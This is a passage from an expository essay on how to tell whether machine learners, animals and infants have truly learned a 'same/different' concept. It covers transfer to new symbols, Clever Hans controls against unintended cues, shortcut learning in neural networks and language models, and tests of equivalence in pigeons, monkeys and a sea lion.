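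Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that training all the layers does not solve the problem. Before training, the weights attached to the columns for Q and Z are random, and no training pair distinguishes the two letters. The network therefore gives Q Q and Q Z the same output, a, on average over random starts. The labels are +1 and −1, so the larger of (a − 1)² and (a + 1)² is at least 1, which is the squared error of a model that always outputs 0. More training cannot bring the larger value below 1. This result is a little weaker than the one for trees, because a single network may give different answers to different new pairs, although its answers are not systematically related to whether the pairs match.

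The theorem about transformers is limited too, because it covers only one attention layer of unlimited width, with a cosine function in the feed-forward part that the researchers chose for mathematical convenience. In experiments on a related task with three-symbol strings, ordinary small transformers also learned to handle new symbols, but they needed a very large number of examples for such a simple task. Models in which only the last layer was trained needed even more. Adding one adjustable number to each attention head, the unit that does the comparison, made it easier for the head to detect that two positions contain the same symbol. This cut the amount of data needed by about a factor of ten on several tasks.

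### When plain networks succeed

The proof that plain networks fail depends on how the symbols are encoded. In *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, Tong and Pehlevan (2025) represented each symbol as a fixed list of random numbers, using the same list in both positions. They trained a plain two-layer network on a few symbols and tested it on newly drawn lists. Every symbol encoded this way uses all the input weights, so what the network learns from old symbols can apply to new ones. If each symbol has its own column instead, a new symbol activates weights that training had no reason to adjust for it.

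Tong and Pehlevan derive an approximate formula for accuracy on new symbols after training on L symbols, where L is at least 3:

accuracy ≈ ½ + ½Φ(√(2(L² − L) ÷ (13(π − 2))))

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The formula gives about 91% for 3 training symbols, 97% for 5 and 99.8% for 8, and simulations closely match it.

The researchers also worked out how the network does this. Some of its units add corresponding entries of the two lists, and others subtract one from the other. When the symbols match, the subtraction gives zero, so only the units that push the output towards "same" remain active. When the symbols differ, the subtracting units respond, and the network gives them more weight. It has therefore learned to compute a difference much like the one a person had to supply to the trees. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*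 reports that networks can also learn the two-level version of the task if the encoding spreads each symbol over many numbers.

These results apply to what Tong and Pehlevan call rich learning, in which training substantially changes the network's internal representations. In lazy learning, the representations barely change, and the number of symbols the network needs can grow with the square of the lists' length. But the richest network did worst when the task was to judge whether two photographs showed the same kind of thing, possibly because it fitted the training images too closely.

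Tong and Pehlevan speculate that pigeons may resemble lazy networks and that people may resemble rich ones, but they acknowledge that it is unclear how to measure richness in a living brain.

### When transformers fail

The vectors that represent symbols stay random in the theorem's simplified transformer, but training changes them in an ordinary one. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) found in *To See the Unseen* that this change can make unseen symbols nearly indistinguishable.

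The problem arises in models that use the same table of vectors to read tokens and to choose which token to write. Training makes such a model less likely to write tokens that are absent from the data, which pushes those tokens' vectors in much the same direction. Weight decay, a routine penalty on large weights, also shrinks the differences between these vectors. Lazić and colleagues prove, for a simpler training method than the usual one, that two such vectors move closer together at every step once the model fits the data well enough. If each step removed a thousandth of the distance, 37% would remain after 1,000 steps and less than 0.01% after 10,000.

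If Q and Z have almost the same vector, the model receives almost the same input for Q Z as for Q Q and will probably give both the same answer. This is an inference, because the experiments used logic problems with rules such as "if A then B" rather than pairs like these. The researchers kept 100 tokens out of training and used them as symbols in the test. An ordinary transformer failed when even one symbol in a problem was new. With a shortcut for copying symbols from the question and 9,600 different training symbols, it could handle one new symbol but still failed when all of them were new. Models could handle entirely new symbols when the researchers froze the table of vectors at its random starting values.

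Some models also lost an ability during training. With the copying shortcut, models trained on 600 or 2,400 symbols could handle one new symbol early in training but not later. A researcher who tested them only at the end would have concluded that they never learned to do it.

In a same/different experiment, the simplest precaution is to give the transformer a separate output layer with only two options, "same" and "different". Training should then not push together the vectors of letters missing from the training data, though weight decay may still shrink them.

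Pretrained models show signs of the same problem. The Gemma 3 models have 99 tokens that their developers left unused. Lazić and colleagues measured how closely the vectors of these tokens point in the same direction, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. In the smallest model, the average was 0.78 for unused tokens and 0.09 for ordinary ones. In the largest, it was 0.24 and 0.01. When the researchers trained the smallest model further on logic problems, it took about 5,000 steps to reach 90% accuracy with unused tokens as symbols, but fewer than 500 with letters or adjectives. If a transfer test uses unused tokens as new symbols, a model may fail because it cannot tell them apart.

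### Rule learners with and without variables

For a rule learner that uses inductive logic programming, transfer depends on which rules it is allowed to write. In this example, the learner gets two positive examples, same(k,k) and same(r,r), and one negative example, same(k,r). Lowercase letters are constants, which name particular symbols, and capital letters are variables. A rule covers an example if replacing the rule's variables with constants produces that example. The same variable must get the same constant wherever it appears.

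| Candidate | Covers k k and r r? | Covers k r? |
|---|---|---|
| same(A,B) | yes | yes |
| same(k,k) | only k k | no |
| same(k,k) and same(r,r) | yes | no |
| same(A,A) | yes | no |

Cropper and Dumančić call a set of rules complete if it implies every positive example and consistent if it implies no negative one. Two candidates in the table meet both conditions, so the examples don't rule out either: the list of two constant pairs and the general rule same(A,A). A system that ranks shorter answers higher will choose the general rule, which has one clause instead of two. With 128 matching pairs in training, the list would need 128 clauses and the general rule would still need one.

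Cropper and Dumančić say that these systems can often learn from a single example. But if k k were the only positive example here, same(k,k) and same(A,A) would be equally short, so the system would choose the general rule, same(A,A), only if it were also set to favor rules that cover more cases.

Once the learner has the rule same(A,A), it can classify pairs of symbols that weren't in its examples. The rule covers q q because A can stand for q, and it does not cover q z. The learner scores 100% on new pairs.

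The experimenter can also allow only constants in the rules, for example by using mode declarations, which *Normative design using inductive learning (2011)* describes as specifying where a rule may have variables and where it must have constants. The program then cannot find the general rule, and the best it can do is list the matching pairs seen in training, which do not include q q. Such programs usually treat anything they cannot prove as false, so the program answers "different" for every pair of new symbols and scores 50%.

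### Perfect scores from different rules

*The MONK's Problems* (Thrun, Bala and colleagues, 1991) shows both kinds of rule in real output. It compared a wide range of learning programs on three artificial tasks about robots. Supporters of each program, often its creators, ran it, so poor scores are unlikely to be due to clumsy use. In one task, a robot belonged to the class if its head and body had the same shape or its jacket was red. There were three possible shapes and 432 possible robots. The programs were trained on 124 of the robots and tested on all 432.

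An inductive logic program called mFOIL, a program called AQ17-HCI and a neural network all scored 100%. One of mFOIL's two rules required the head and body shapes to be the same, and the other required a red jacket. AQ17-HCI instead built the shape condition from three separate cases: both round, both square or both octagonal.

Among the decision tree programs, ID3 scored 98.6% or 83.2%, depending on how it selected its training examples, and TDIDT scored 75.7%. An ordinary tree has no single test for whether two columns are equal, so it has to check the shapes one at a time. A third program, Assistant Professional, still found a tree that classified every robot correctly.

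The test covered every possible robot, so the perfect scores show that the systems classified them all the same way. But it used only the three shapes seen in training. A robot with a triangular head, a triangular body and a blue jacket would fit mFOIL's rules but none of AQ17-HCI's three cases. The researchers had no reason to test such a robot, since they wanted to compare accuracy on the original ones.

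### Who supplied the relation

Another of the programs compared, AQ17-DCI, falls between the trees given a ready-made difference column and a learner that discovers the comparison for itself. Its designers supplied comparison as one of several operations, and the program selected which operation to use and which columns to apply it to. It combined pairs of columns by addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and comparison, scored each result by how well it separated the classes, and kept the good ones, including a comparison of the head with the body.

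The other successful learners also had help. In a logical rule, repeating a variable already means "the same thing in both places", so same(A,A) uses a notion of identity built into the notation. Someone also has to choose which other relations the rules may use. *Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP (2025)* uses a language model to choose them, so they may come from the text that model was trained on.

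A transformer may also learn the relation during pretraining. Boix-Adserà and colleagues found that a pretrained GPT-2, an early language model, learned a template task better than a copy that started from random weights. Some of the pretrained model's attention heads already tended strongly to match identical tokens, which may explain the advantage.

Before any learner starts, someone has to turn printed marks into tokens or constants. Whoever turns two printed Ks into k has already recognized them as the same letter. A learner that works from images has to recognize this itself.

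These systems could all have learned "same" even though each was given part of it, because every learner starts with some machinery. Even pigeons have brains that evolved long before the experiment. It is more useful to ask how much each system had to learn from the training examples. A researcher could give the trees twenty extra columns, such as the sum, the product and the larger of the two codes, as well as the difference, and count how many examples they need before they rely on the difference. Success would then be evidence that the trees selected the relation, unlike success with a single ready-made column.

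As with pretraining, who supplied the relation affects what we can claim a learner acquired from the examples, but not what we can claim about the finished system's answers. Transfer on this one task can support at most the claim that the systems agree over a stated range. The table gives the predicted transfer to pairs in which both symbols are new.

| Learner | Encoding | Predicted transfer | Attribution it would support |
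|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | One column per symbol and place | 50% | Agreement on training symbols only |
| Boosted trees | Codes 2, 4 … 16 | 100% for odd codes from 1 to 15; 50% for codes from 17 upwards | Agreement over codes that fall in separate intervals |
| Boosted trees | Codes plus the size of their difference | 100% for whole-number codes | Agreement over whole-number codes, with the comparison supplied |
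| Plain network | One column per symbol and place | No systematic difference between matching and non-matching pairs | Agreement on training symbols only |
| Plain network, rich learning | One fixed random list per symbol | About 97% after 5 training symbols | Approximate agreement over new lists of the same kind |
| Simplified transformer of the theorem | Tokens with fixed random vectors | Approaches 100% as examples and diversity increase | Agreement over new symbols, given enough varied training |
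| Transformer with one trained table for reading and writing | Tokens absent from training | Probably near 50% if their vectors collapse | Agreement on training symbols only |
| Rule learner with shared variables | Constants | 100% | Agreement over all symbols, with identity supplied by the notation |
| Rule learner with constants only | Constants | 50% | Agreement on training symbols only |

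## Ruling out unintended cues

A learner can do well on new items without having the intended concept if they contain the same unintended cue as the old ones. The network that Tartaglini and colleagues trained on coloured shapes scored perfectly on new coloured shapes, even though it relied mostly on colour and texture. A test condition that removes or reverses such a cue is called a Clever Hans control, after a horse that became famous in Berlin in 1904.

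### What Hans did

The horse Hans was taught for four years by his owner, Mr. von Osten, with methods borrowed from elementary schools. Hans answered by tapping a forefoot, moving his head or walking up to an object. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes the feats that won the horse admirers. Hans did sums, told the time and worked out dates. Asked what a woman was holding in her hand, he spelled "Schirm", the German word for a parasol, by tapping the row and place of each letter in a table. When several musical notes clashed, he tapped the number of the one to leave out. Experienced educators put him at the level of a child of 13 or 14.

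In September 1904, thirteen people examined Hans to find out whether his questioners were using tricks. They included a circus manager, a zoo director and the psychologist Carl Stumpf. Each watched a different part of von Osten's body, and none of them saw a signal. In their report, they ruled out deliberate signals, as well as unintentional ones "of the kind which are at present familiar".

The September 1904 report on the horse Hans gave no opinion on how he produced his answers and called for a serious investigation. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* goes further than the report did when it says that a 1904 study found the horse's abilities genuine.

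### Questions nobody could answer

Stumpf, Pfungst and a colleague, Erich von Hornbostel, carried out that investigation over the following months, mostly in a tent in von Osten's courtyard. Hans answered reliably only for von Osten and one other man, so Pfungst befriended the horse until it answered him just as reliably.

The main test was to ask Hans questions when the questioner did not know the answer. For sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another. Each man knew only his own number, so only Hans could have known the total. They then repeated the sum knowing both numbers.

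| Task | Correct when the questioner did not know the answer | Correct when he did |
|---|---|---|
| Reading numerals on cards | 8% of 49 trials | 98% of 42 trials |
| Finding a written word | 0 of 12 | 14 of 14 |
| Adding two numbers | 3 of 31 | 29 of 31 |
| Counting balls | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial so that nobody could blame the failures on tiredness or an unfamiliar procedure. Hans's supporters instead said that he failed because he could tell when a questioner didn't know the answer, and lost respect for that person. A spelling test makes this hard to believe. Pfungst asked for the words "Arm", "Rom" and "Hans" when he knew the positions of only two letters in the table, "a" and "s". Hans got those two letters right and all the others wrong. If the supporters were right, he must have lost or regained respect for Pfungst partway through a word.

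It was also important that nobody else present knew the answer. Hans gave the right day of the week for 4 of 14 dates, but his keeper, who was standing nearby, knew those four. Hans failed when Pfungst asked about more distant dates, which the keeper could not work out either.

### How Pfungst found the cue

These trials showed that Hans needed help from somebody who knew the answer. To find out which sense he used, Pfungst fitted him with large blinders and stood where the horse could hear him but not see him. Hans got 2 of 35 answers right when he certainly could not see Pfungst, and 50 of 56 when he could. In 11 other trials, nobody could tell whether he had managed to see Pfungst, and he got 2 right.

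Smaller blinders had left it unclear in some trials whether Hans could see the questioner. He was right in 24% of the 25 trials in which he certainly could not, but in 72% of the 39 unclear ones. Von Osten counted the unclear trials as unseen, which would raise the score for unseen trials to about 53%. Pfungst says several observers had made this mistake.

The cue was a movement of the head. After asking a question, people bent forward slightly to watch the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they raised their heads with a tiny jerk, and he stopped. They did this without knowing it, and so did Pfungst until he noticed the movement in von Osten.

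Observers with stopwatches checked whether the questioner's head moved before the horse stopped tapping. The timings for Pfungst and the other regular questioner mostly fitted the explanation, but those for von Osten, whose movements were the smallest, were less clear. His head moved first in more than half of the trials in only three of six series.

The strongest evidence came when Pfungst made the movements on purpose. When he asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but kept his own head down until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six trials of this sort gave similar results. Hans also began tapping when Pfungst stooped to write a note, whether or not anyone had asked a question.

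Stumpf reported on 9 December 1904 that Hans was responding to slight changes in posture, although Mitchell's lecture dates the solution to 1907. Pfungst found that a questioner could turn his back on the horse and still get correct answers, which conflicts with the lecture's description of the cue as facial expressions.

Pfungst's method also works for other learners. The researcher names a cue that could produce the right answers, finds cases in which the cue and the concept predict different answers, and tests the learner on them. For 3 plus 4, Hans should have tapped 7 if he could add, but 14 if he was waiting for a head movement that Pfungst made at the fourteenth tap.

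Stumpf went further and took Hans's failure as support for the old view that animals, at least up to the hoofed mammals, cannot think in concepts. Hans's failure is weak evidence for such a broad claim. During training, the helpful head movement accompanied the right answer, so Hans could earn his carrots without learning to count. The experiments show what one horse learned under those conditions, and another teaching method might have produced a different result.

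### Pigeons and the variety in a display

In one experiment with pigeons, the rival cue is much closer to the concept. Young and Wasserman's *Simultaneous Same-Different Discrimination* describes training four pigeons with displays of 16 computer icons. The birds pecked one button for "same" displays, in which all 16 icons were identical, and another for "different" displays, in which no two were alike. After 4,800 trials they were right 93% of the time, and they scored 79% on displays made from 16 new icons.

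The birds might have been judging whether the icons were identical, or they might have been judging how much variety the display contained. *An Information-Theoretic Account of Same-Different Discrimination* measures variety by entropy, a quantity from information theory:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of the display taken up by one kind of icon, and the sum covers every kind present. If all the icons are identical, p is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the entropy is 0 bits. With 16 different icons, each has a share of 1/16 and contributes 1/16 × 4 = 0.25 bits, for a total of 4 bits. With two different icons, each contributes 1/2 × 1 = 0.5 bits, for a total of 1 bit.

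Testing with new icons cannot distinguish the two explanations, because 16 new icons that all differ also have an entropy of 4 bits. Young and Wasserman therefore tested the birds on mixtures.

| Display | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|
| 16 identical icons | 0 |
| One icon 13 times and three others once each | 0.99 |
| Two icons, 8 times each | 1 |
| Four icons, 4 times each | 2 |
| Eight icons, twice each | 3 |
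| 16 different icons | 4 |

The pigeons chose "different" more often as the variety of icons in a display increased, whereas a bird that called a display "same" only when all the icons matched would have called every mixture "different". The trend held even among mixtures that all contained four kinds of icon, so the pigeons were not just counting the kinds. Across three experiments, entropy accounted for 85% of the variation in responses between types of display, compared with 70% for the number of kinds and 60% for the frequency of the most common icon.

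Displays of two icons provided another test. If the pigeons had learned that 0 bits means "same" and 4 bits means "different", they should treat two different icons, at 1 bit, as "same", and they did. A learner that was checking whether the icons matched should not make this mistake.

Pigeons still did better with more icons when their training included small displays from the start. Young, Wasserman and Garner, in *Effects of Number of Items on the Pigeon's Discrimination*, trained pigeons with 2, 4, 8, 12 and 16 icons, and found that more icons helped only on "different" displays, where extra icons raise the entropy. In another experiment that Katz and colleagues cite, pigeons' accuracy fell to chance with two items.

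Katz and colleagues conclude that a same/different test should use only two items, since anyone who has the concept should be able to apply it to a pair. Pairs remove cues such as one icon standing out among many, but they cannot separate entropy from identity, because every matching pair has an entropy of 0 bits and every non-matching pair has 1 bit. To tell which one a learner uses, an experimenter could train it on pairs and then show it 15 identical icons and one odd one. That display has an entropy of about 0.34 bits, closer to a matching pair than to a non-matching one. A learner that uses entropy should tend to call it "same", and one that requires every icon to match should call it "different".

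Wasserman, Young and Fagot, in *Effects of number of items on the baboon's discrimination*, report that baboons also did better with more icons. With only two or four, however, they mostly favoured one response position, whatever the display. Castro, Young and Wasserman, in *Effects of number of items and visual display variability*, found that some people respond to mixtures much as pigeons and baboons do. They suggest that sensitivity to variety may underlie same/different judgments. If so, it may be wrong to call entropy an unintended cue, and the pigeons could have an early or graded form of the concept. That form still isn't the concept that sorts K R from K K, since these birds put two different items in the wrong group.

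### The infants and the bouncing puppet

Separating the cue from the concept was harder in the infant studies. In a 2007 experiment, Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom showed infants a wooden "climber" with large eyes that tried and failed to get up a hill. A helper puppet then pushed it up, and a hinderer puppet pushed it down. Afterward, infants of 6 and 10 months mostly reached for the helper.

Hamlin and her colleagues tested a rival explanation, that infants like upward movement, by replacing the climber with an eyeless block that never moved by itself. The infants no longer preferred the puppet that pushed upwards. But the original climber also bounced when it reached the top, and never after being pushed down.

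In *Social Evaluation or Simple Association*, Scarf, Imuta and colleagues (2012) separated the bouncing from the helping. They showed the scenes to three groups of 16 infants aged about 10 months.

| When the climber bounced | Infants who chose the helper |
|---|---|
| After help, as in 2007 | 12 of 16 |
| After hindrance | 4 of 16 |
| After both | 8 of 16 |

The infants chose the puppet paired with the bounce, as the rival explanation predicted. The experimenter who offered the puppets did not know which was which, and the parents kept their eyes closed, so neither could cue the infants as von Osten had cued Hans.

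But the new scenes also differed from the old ones in other ways. In 2007 the climber's pupils had pointed up the hill, but in the 2012 version they were loose and often pointed down. In *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, Hamlin (2015) argues that infants may not have understood that this climber wanted to reach the top. If so, they had no reason to see either puppet as helpful, and may have chosen based on the bounce instead.

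Hamlin made new scenes to test this. When the climber looked uphill and never bounced, 19 of 25 infants chose the helper. When it bounced without looking uphill, only 12 of 25 did. Hamlin showed another group the videos that Scarf and colleagues published, in which the climber bounced after being helped, and only 9 of 24 chose the helper. The bounce therefore seemed neither necessary for the preference nor enough to produce it.

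Later replications cast doubt on the preference itself. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers*, had detailed advice from Hamlin on the procedure, and 16 of their 32 infants chose the helper. The 2024 replication in 37 laboratories found no significant preference either. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* reports a preference, but it used a different scene and measured where infants looked instead of what they reached for.

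The main lesson of the dispute is that a control should change only the suspected cue. The dispute also shows the danger of explaining a small result before confirming it. If infants in general have no preference in the hill scene, there is no preference for helping or bouncing to explain. Researchers should likewise confirm that a model's high score holds up across fresh runs and test items before arguing about which cue the model uses.

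### Shortcuts in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers call a cue of this sort a shortcut. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a well-known example in a program that recognised objects in photographs. The researchers mapped which parts of each picture contributed to the program's answer and found that for horses it often relied on a line of text in the corner. This text named the picture's source and appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures in the training set. When the researchers pasted the text onto a picture of a car, the program classified the picture as a horse. A deep neural network was about as accurate on horses but relied on the animal and its rider.

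Language models of that period had similar problems. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the second sentence alone. It got about 67% of the answers right on one large dataset, where guessing would get about a third. The people who wrote the sentences had left clues, such as using "nobody" when they needed a contradiction. Researchers call a score of this kind a partial-input baseline.

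McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built a test called HANS in which the cue and the concept lead to different answers. The standard test asks whether one sentence implies another, and models could often get it right by answering "yes" whenever the words in the two sentences overlapped. HANS therefore included pairs such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor", where the words overlap but the first sentence does not imply the second. Models that did well on the standard test scored far below chance on most pairs of this kind.

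More recently, Mitchell's group found in the coloured-grid study that the models' correct answers came with an unintended rule more often than people's did. OpenAI's o3 had scored 87.5% on one set of the grid puzzles, called ARC. Mitchell's group used a simpler collection, ConceptARC, in which each puzzle tests one basic idea, such as horizontal versus vertical or inside versus outside.

One puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes produced three kinds of result. Claude stated a rule like the one people gave. The rule from o3 ignored direction and did not fit the examples, but by chance it produced the correct grid. Gemini's rule used the digits that stood for the colours, and it fitted the examples but produced a wrong grid. Mitchell reports that the unintended rules generally relied more on surface details, such as particular colours and code numbers, than on the ideas the puzzles were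 meant to test.

The models could also do worse than their grasp of a rule would suggest. When given the puzzles as pictures, they did badly, but sometimes they stated the intended rule and then misjudged the size of the grid. Newer models have replaced these, so the results are mainly of historical interest. A more direct control than asking for the rule would be to change which digit stands for each colour and check whether the answers change, as they should if the model's rule is about digits rather than colours.

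### Controls for the letter task

The same methods can be applied to pairs of letters. Suppose an experimenter trains a learner on 200 pairs, half of them matching, made from every other letter of the alphabet from A to O. By accident, A, C, E or G comes first in 80 of the 100 matching pairs but in only 20 of the others. The learner could arrive at any of three solutions:

- The first-letter solution answers "same" if the pair begins with A, C, E or G.
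- The distance solution answers "same" if the letters are less than 1.5 places apart in the alphabet.
- The identity solution answers "same" if the letters match.

The table gives the balanced accuracy that each solution should produce.

| Test | First letter | Distance | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test pairs, made like the training pairs | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Relevant part removed: the second letter replaced at random, scored against the original answer | 80% | 50% | 50% |
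| First-letter cue reversed: matching pairs begin with I, K, M or O, the others with A, C, E or G | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Distance in conflict: the non-matching pairs are neighbours, such as A B and K L, with first letters balanced | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Learner retrained on shuffled labels | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Ordinary test, scored by somebody who does not know the answers | 80% | 100% | 100% |

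Replacing the second letter destroys the relation, so a learner that still scores 80% must be using the first letter. If a fresh copy trained only on first letters scores 80%, the data contain a first-letter cue, but a model that sees both letters may not be using it. A score of 50% would not rule out other unintended cues, since a cue such as distance involves both letters.

The tests with the cue reversed or in conflict are the most informative, because the solutions then give different answers. Each test works only for the cue it targets. The distance solution gets a perfect score on the first-letter test, and only the test with neighbouring letters reveals it.

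In the shuffled-label control, the experimenter randomly reassigns the answers before any other step, then repeats the whole procedure and scores the result against the shuffled answers. No learner should beat chance, because there is nothing left to learn. If one does, information about the test answers has probably leaked into training. This could happen if the experimenter added a column with the average answer for each letter, calculated from all the pairs, including the test pairs. Shuffling can't reveal the first-letter cue, because it also breaks the link between that cue and the answers.

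Scoring without knowledge of the answers guards against the experimenter's own expectations. Von Osten believed that Hans could hear his master's unspoken questions, and tested this by blocking the supposed sound with devices such as ear-muffs. Hans got 19 of 20 answers wrong when the sound was supposedly blocked, and all 28 right when it was not. When Pfungst repeated the tests, Hans got some answers right even when the sound was supposedly blocked. Von Osten had apparently produced the result he expected without meaning to.

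A computer can score one-word answers from a model, so bias is more likely where people make decisions, such as how to interpret a rambling reply or whether to exclude a run as failed. The people making these decisions should not know which pairs match. The experimenter should also generate all the prompts from one template, because someone writing them by hand may phrase the matching pairs differently.

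### Why each learner needs its own list

A cue matters only if the learner can detect it and use it. Hans noticed head movements that trained observers had missed, and he responded to them accurately from up to three and a half metres away. People who looked only for signals they could see themselves would have concluded that he wasn't using any. Similarly, a person looking at the letters K and L may not think about alphabetical order, but decision trees that receive the letters as 11 and 12 are given that order automatically.

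| Learner | A cue it might use | Pairs or changes that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees with number codes | Closeness in the alphabet | Neighbouring letters, such as A B |
| Boosted trees with a row-number column | Position in the file, if matching pairs come first | The same pairs in a new order |
| Transformer trained from scratch | Which letters usually come first in matching pairs | Pairs that reverse this pattern |
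| Pretrained language model | Memory of published test questions | Newly written questions |
| Rule learner | A supplied relation that happens to fit, such as "both letters are vowels" | K K and A E |
| Image network | Shared colour and texture | Different shapes with the same colour and texture |

The list also has to cover help that the experimenter supplied on purpose, such as a ready-made difference column for the trees.

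Different learners may also pick up the same cue, especially if they train on the same flawed data. If the trees and a small neural network both receive number codes and learn the distance solution, they will agree on all 676 pairs of capital letters, including the 50 neighbouring pairs that both get wrong. If the test contains no neighbouring pairs, both will score 100%, and a researcher may conclude that they share the concept "same".

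The two learners share a rule that treats letters as equivalent if they are no more than one place apart. The researcher is right that they agree over the whole range, but has misnamed the rule. Adding a third kind of learner trained on the same pairs would not help much, because it could make the same mistake. Testing all three on new pairs that separate distance from identity would show which rule each one uses.

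### Does the list of cues ever end?

A critic can always suggest one more cue. Hamlin describes a long dispute in developmental psychology in which some researchers reject every rich interpretation because a simpler one is always possible. If researchers had to eliminate every conceivable cue before attributing a concept, they could never attribute one.

Pfungst avoided this problem by first asking Hans questions whose answers nobody present knew, which checked for many cues at once. People had suggested that Hans was responding to von Osten's hat, his long coat, his smell or even "N-rays" from his brain. None of these could have given Hans an answer that nobody present knew. Testing them one at a time would have taken months, and people would have kept suggesting more. Once Hans failed those trials, Pfungst had good reason to search for a specific cue, and he could narrow the search by blocking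 one sense at a time.

Constructing the test and training pairs at random serves a similar purpose for models. The experimenter can draw the first letter at random, toss a coin to decide whether the pair will match, and then either repeat the letter or draw a different one at random. In the long run, neither letter alone helps predict the answer. Randomizing the order of the pairs, the typeface and the position on the screen removes many other accidental cues without the experimenter having to identify each one. A small sample can still contain chance imbalances, so the experimenter should check for them.

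Randomization cannot remove cues that follow from the relation itself. Matching letters always have a distance of zero, and a matching pair always has less variety than a non-matching one. Researchers have to identify these cues and build special tests for them, as Young and Wasserman did with mixed displays. The list is short because it includes only cues that are present in the encoding and would produce the scores already observed.

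Critics need to support their explanations too. Scarf and colleagues accept the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke's guideline that anyone who explains an infant's success by simple sensory processes must provide evidence for those processes. They did so by moving the bounce and predicting what the infants would choose. Likewise, anyone who suspects that a transformer has found a shortcut should say what the shortcut is and which pairs it would get wrong. Until then, the researcher can reasonably claim that the model's success does not depend on any of the cues tested, provided the report lists them.

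## Testing whether the concept is used beyond the trained task

A learner may sort new cases correctly, with every known cue controlled, and still be unable to use the distinction for anything else. *Evidence for a Numerosity Category that is Based on Abstract Qualities*, a study of a bottlenose dolphin, argues that most successes in animal experiments on categories could be "categorization by rote". Richard Herrnstein, whose pigeons sorted photographs of trees, later adopted a stricter standard, which Jitsumori, Siemann and colleagues summarize in *A New Approach to the Formation of Equivalence Classes in Pigeons*. If an animal has a concept, what it learns about some members of a class should spread to the others more than their physical resemblance can explain.

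An experimenter can test whether a learner uses a concept beyond the trained task by giving it a second task that depends on the same distinction, or by changing the facts about a few members of the category and checking whether its responses to the others change too. Both experiments bear on whether the systems use the concept in the same way, which is a stronger claim than that they agree over a range of cases.

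### Vaughan's reversals

In 1988 William Vaughan showed pigeons 40 slides of trees, divided arbitrarily into two sets of 20. Pecking at slides from one set earned food, and pecking at the others did not. Because every slide showed trees, the birds could not tell the sets apart by a common feature and had to learn which slides earned food. Vaughan then swapped the rewards for all 40 slides, let the birds relearn, and repeated the swap many times.

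Vaughan's birds eventually needed to see only a few slides after each swap before they responded correctly to the rest of the set. A bird with 40 separate memories would have had to relearn every slide each time.

Critics replied that this happened only after many swaps of the same slides, so the birds might have learned to reverse each response individually. Hosokawa, Honda and colleagues (2018), in *Behavioral evidence for the use of functional categories during group reversal task*, tested that explanation with two Japanese monkeys. Each picture predicted either fruit juice or salt water. With familiar sets of eight pictures, the monkeys always got the first picture after a swap wrong, since nothing signalled the change. They then got the remaining seven right straight away in 87% of sessions for one monkey and 91% for the other. They needed more than 200 training sessions to reach this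 level.

The monkeys adapted almost as fast with pictures they had first seen that day. They averaged 2.4 and 2.0 rounds to get a whole set right after the swap, where the best possible is two. Larger sets of up to 20 pictures took longer to learn but not detectably longer to reverse, although one monkey contributed only 14 sessions to that comparison.

These results count against the critics' explanation but do not rule out another. A monkey could remember each picture's outcome separately and, after one surprise, do the opposite for every picture. A test that swaps all the outcomes at once cannot detect this strategy, which would work for new pictures and sets of any size without grouping the pictures.

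Teaching a new response to part of a group can show whether the learner extends it to the rest. Zentall and colleagues describe a 1989 experiment in which pigeons learned to choose a circle after seeing either red or vertical lines, and a dot after either green or horizontal lines. The birds then learned to choose blue after red, and white after green. They had never seen the lines paired with blue or white, so doing the opposite of what they remembered would not tell them which color to choose. Most of the birds nevertheless tended to choose blue after vertical lines and white after horizontal ones.

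The vertical lines may have made the birds expect the circle, which they had come to link with blue during training with red. If so, the new learning spread through a shared expectation, and calling it a concept may overstate it. The spread also has limits. Pigeons that had learned to sort 48 pictures and then learned new responses to four of them mostly kept their original responses to the other 44.

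### Equivalence and the sea lion

The psychologist Murray Sidman set a stricter standard. Suppose an animal learns to choose B when shown A, and C when shown B. If it treats the three as equivalent, it should also choose A when shown B (symmetry), C when shown A (transitivity), and each item when shown that same item (reflexivity), all without further training. People who learn to match a spoken word to a picture, and the picture to a written word, usually make the other matches without being taught them.

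Animals mostly do not show equivalence. Pigeons have generally failed the tests of symmetry and transitivity, and in one experiment only one of three chimpanzees showed symmetry, which soon disappeared. The best-known exception is a sea lion that Ronald Schusterman and David Kastak studied in the 1990s. Jitsumori and colleagues consider the evidence from this animal better than that from chimpanzees, but they think the overall case for equivalence in animals is weak. Researchers have also reported success with sea lions on reversals like Vaughan's. If the result from Schusterman and Kastak's sea lion is sound, it shows that equivalence does not require language, but one animal provides little evidence of how common the ability is.

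Jitsumori and colleagues tried to extend the work with pigeons by combining equivalence tests with reward reversals. Their birds learned two sets of four light patterns, A to D. Through repeated reversals, the birds learned that within each set the rewards for A and B changed together, as did those for C and D, A and C, and B and D. The researchers then tested whether the birds would also treat A and D, or B and C, as linked. Two of the four birds passed, each for only one of those pairs.

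To guard against simple memory, the experimenters changed the rewards for one pattern, showed another without rewarding any choice, and then repeated the test with the rewards reversed. A bird that stuck to the last answer it had learned for the second pattern would be right in one test and wrong in the other, averaging 50%, the same as guessing. Only a bird whose choices for the second pattern changed with the rewards for the first could come close to 100%.

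### The vervet mother and the recorded call

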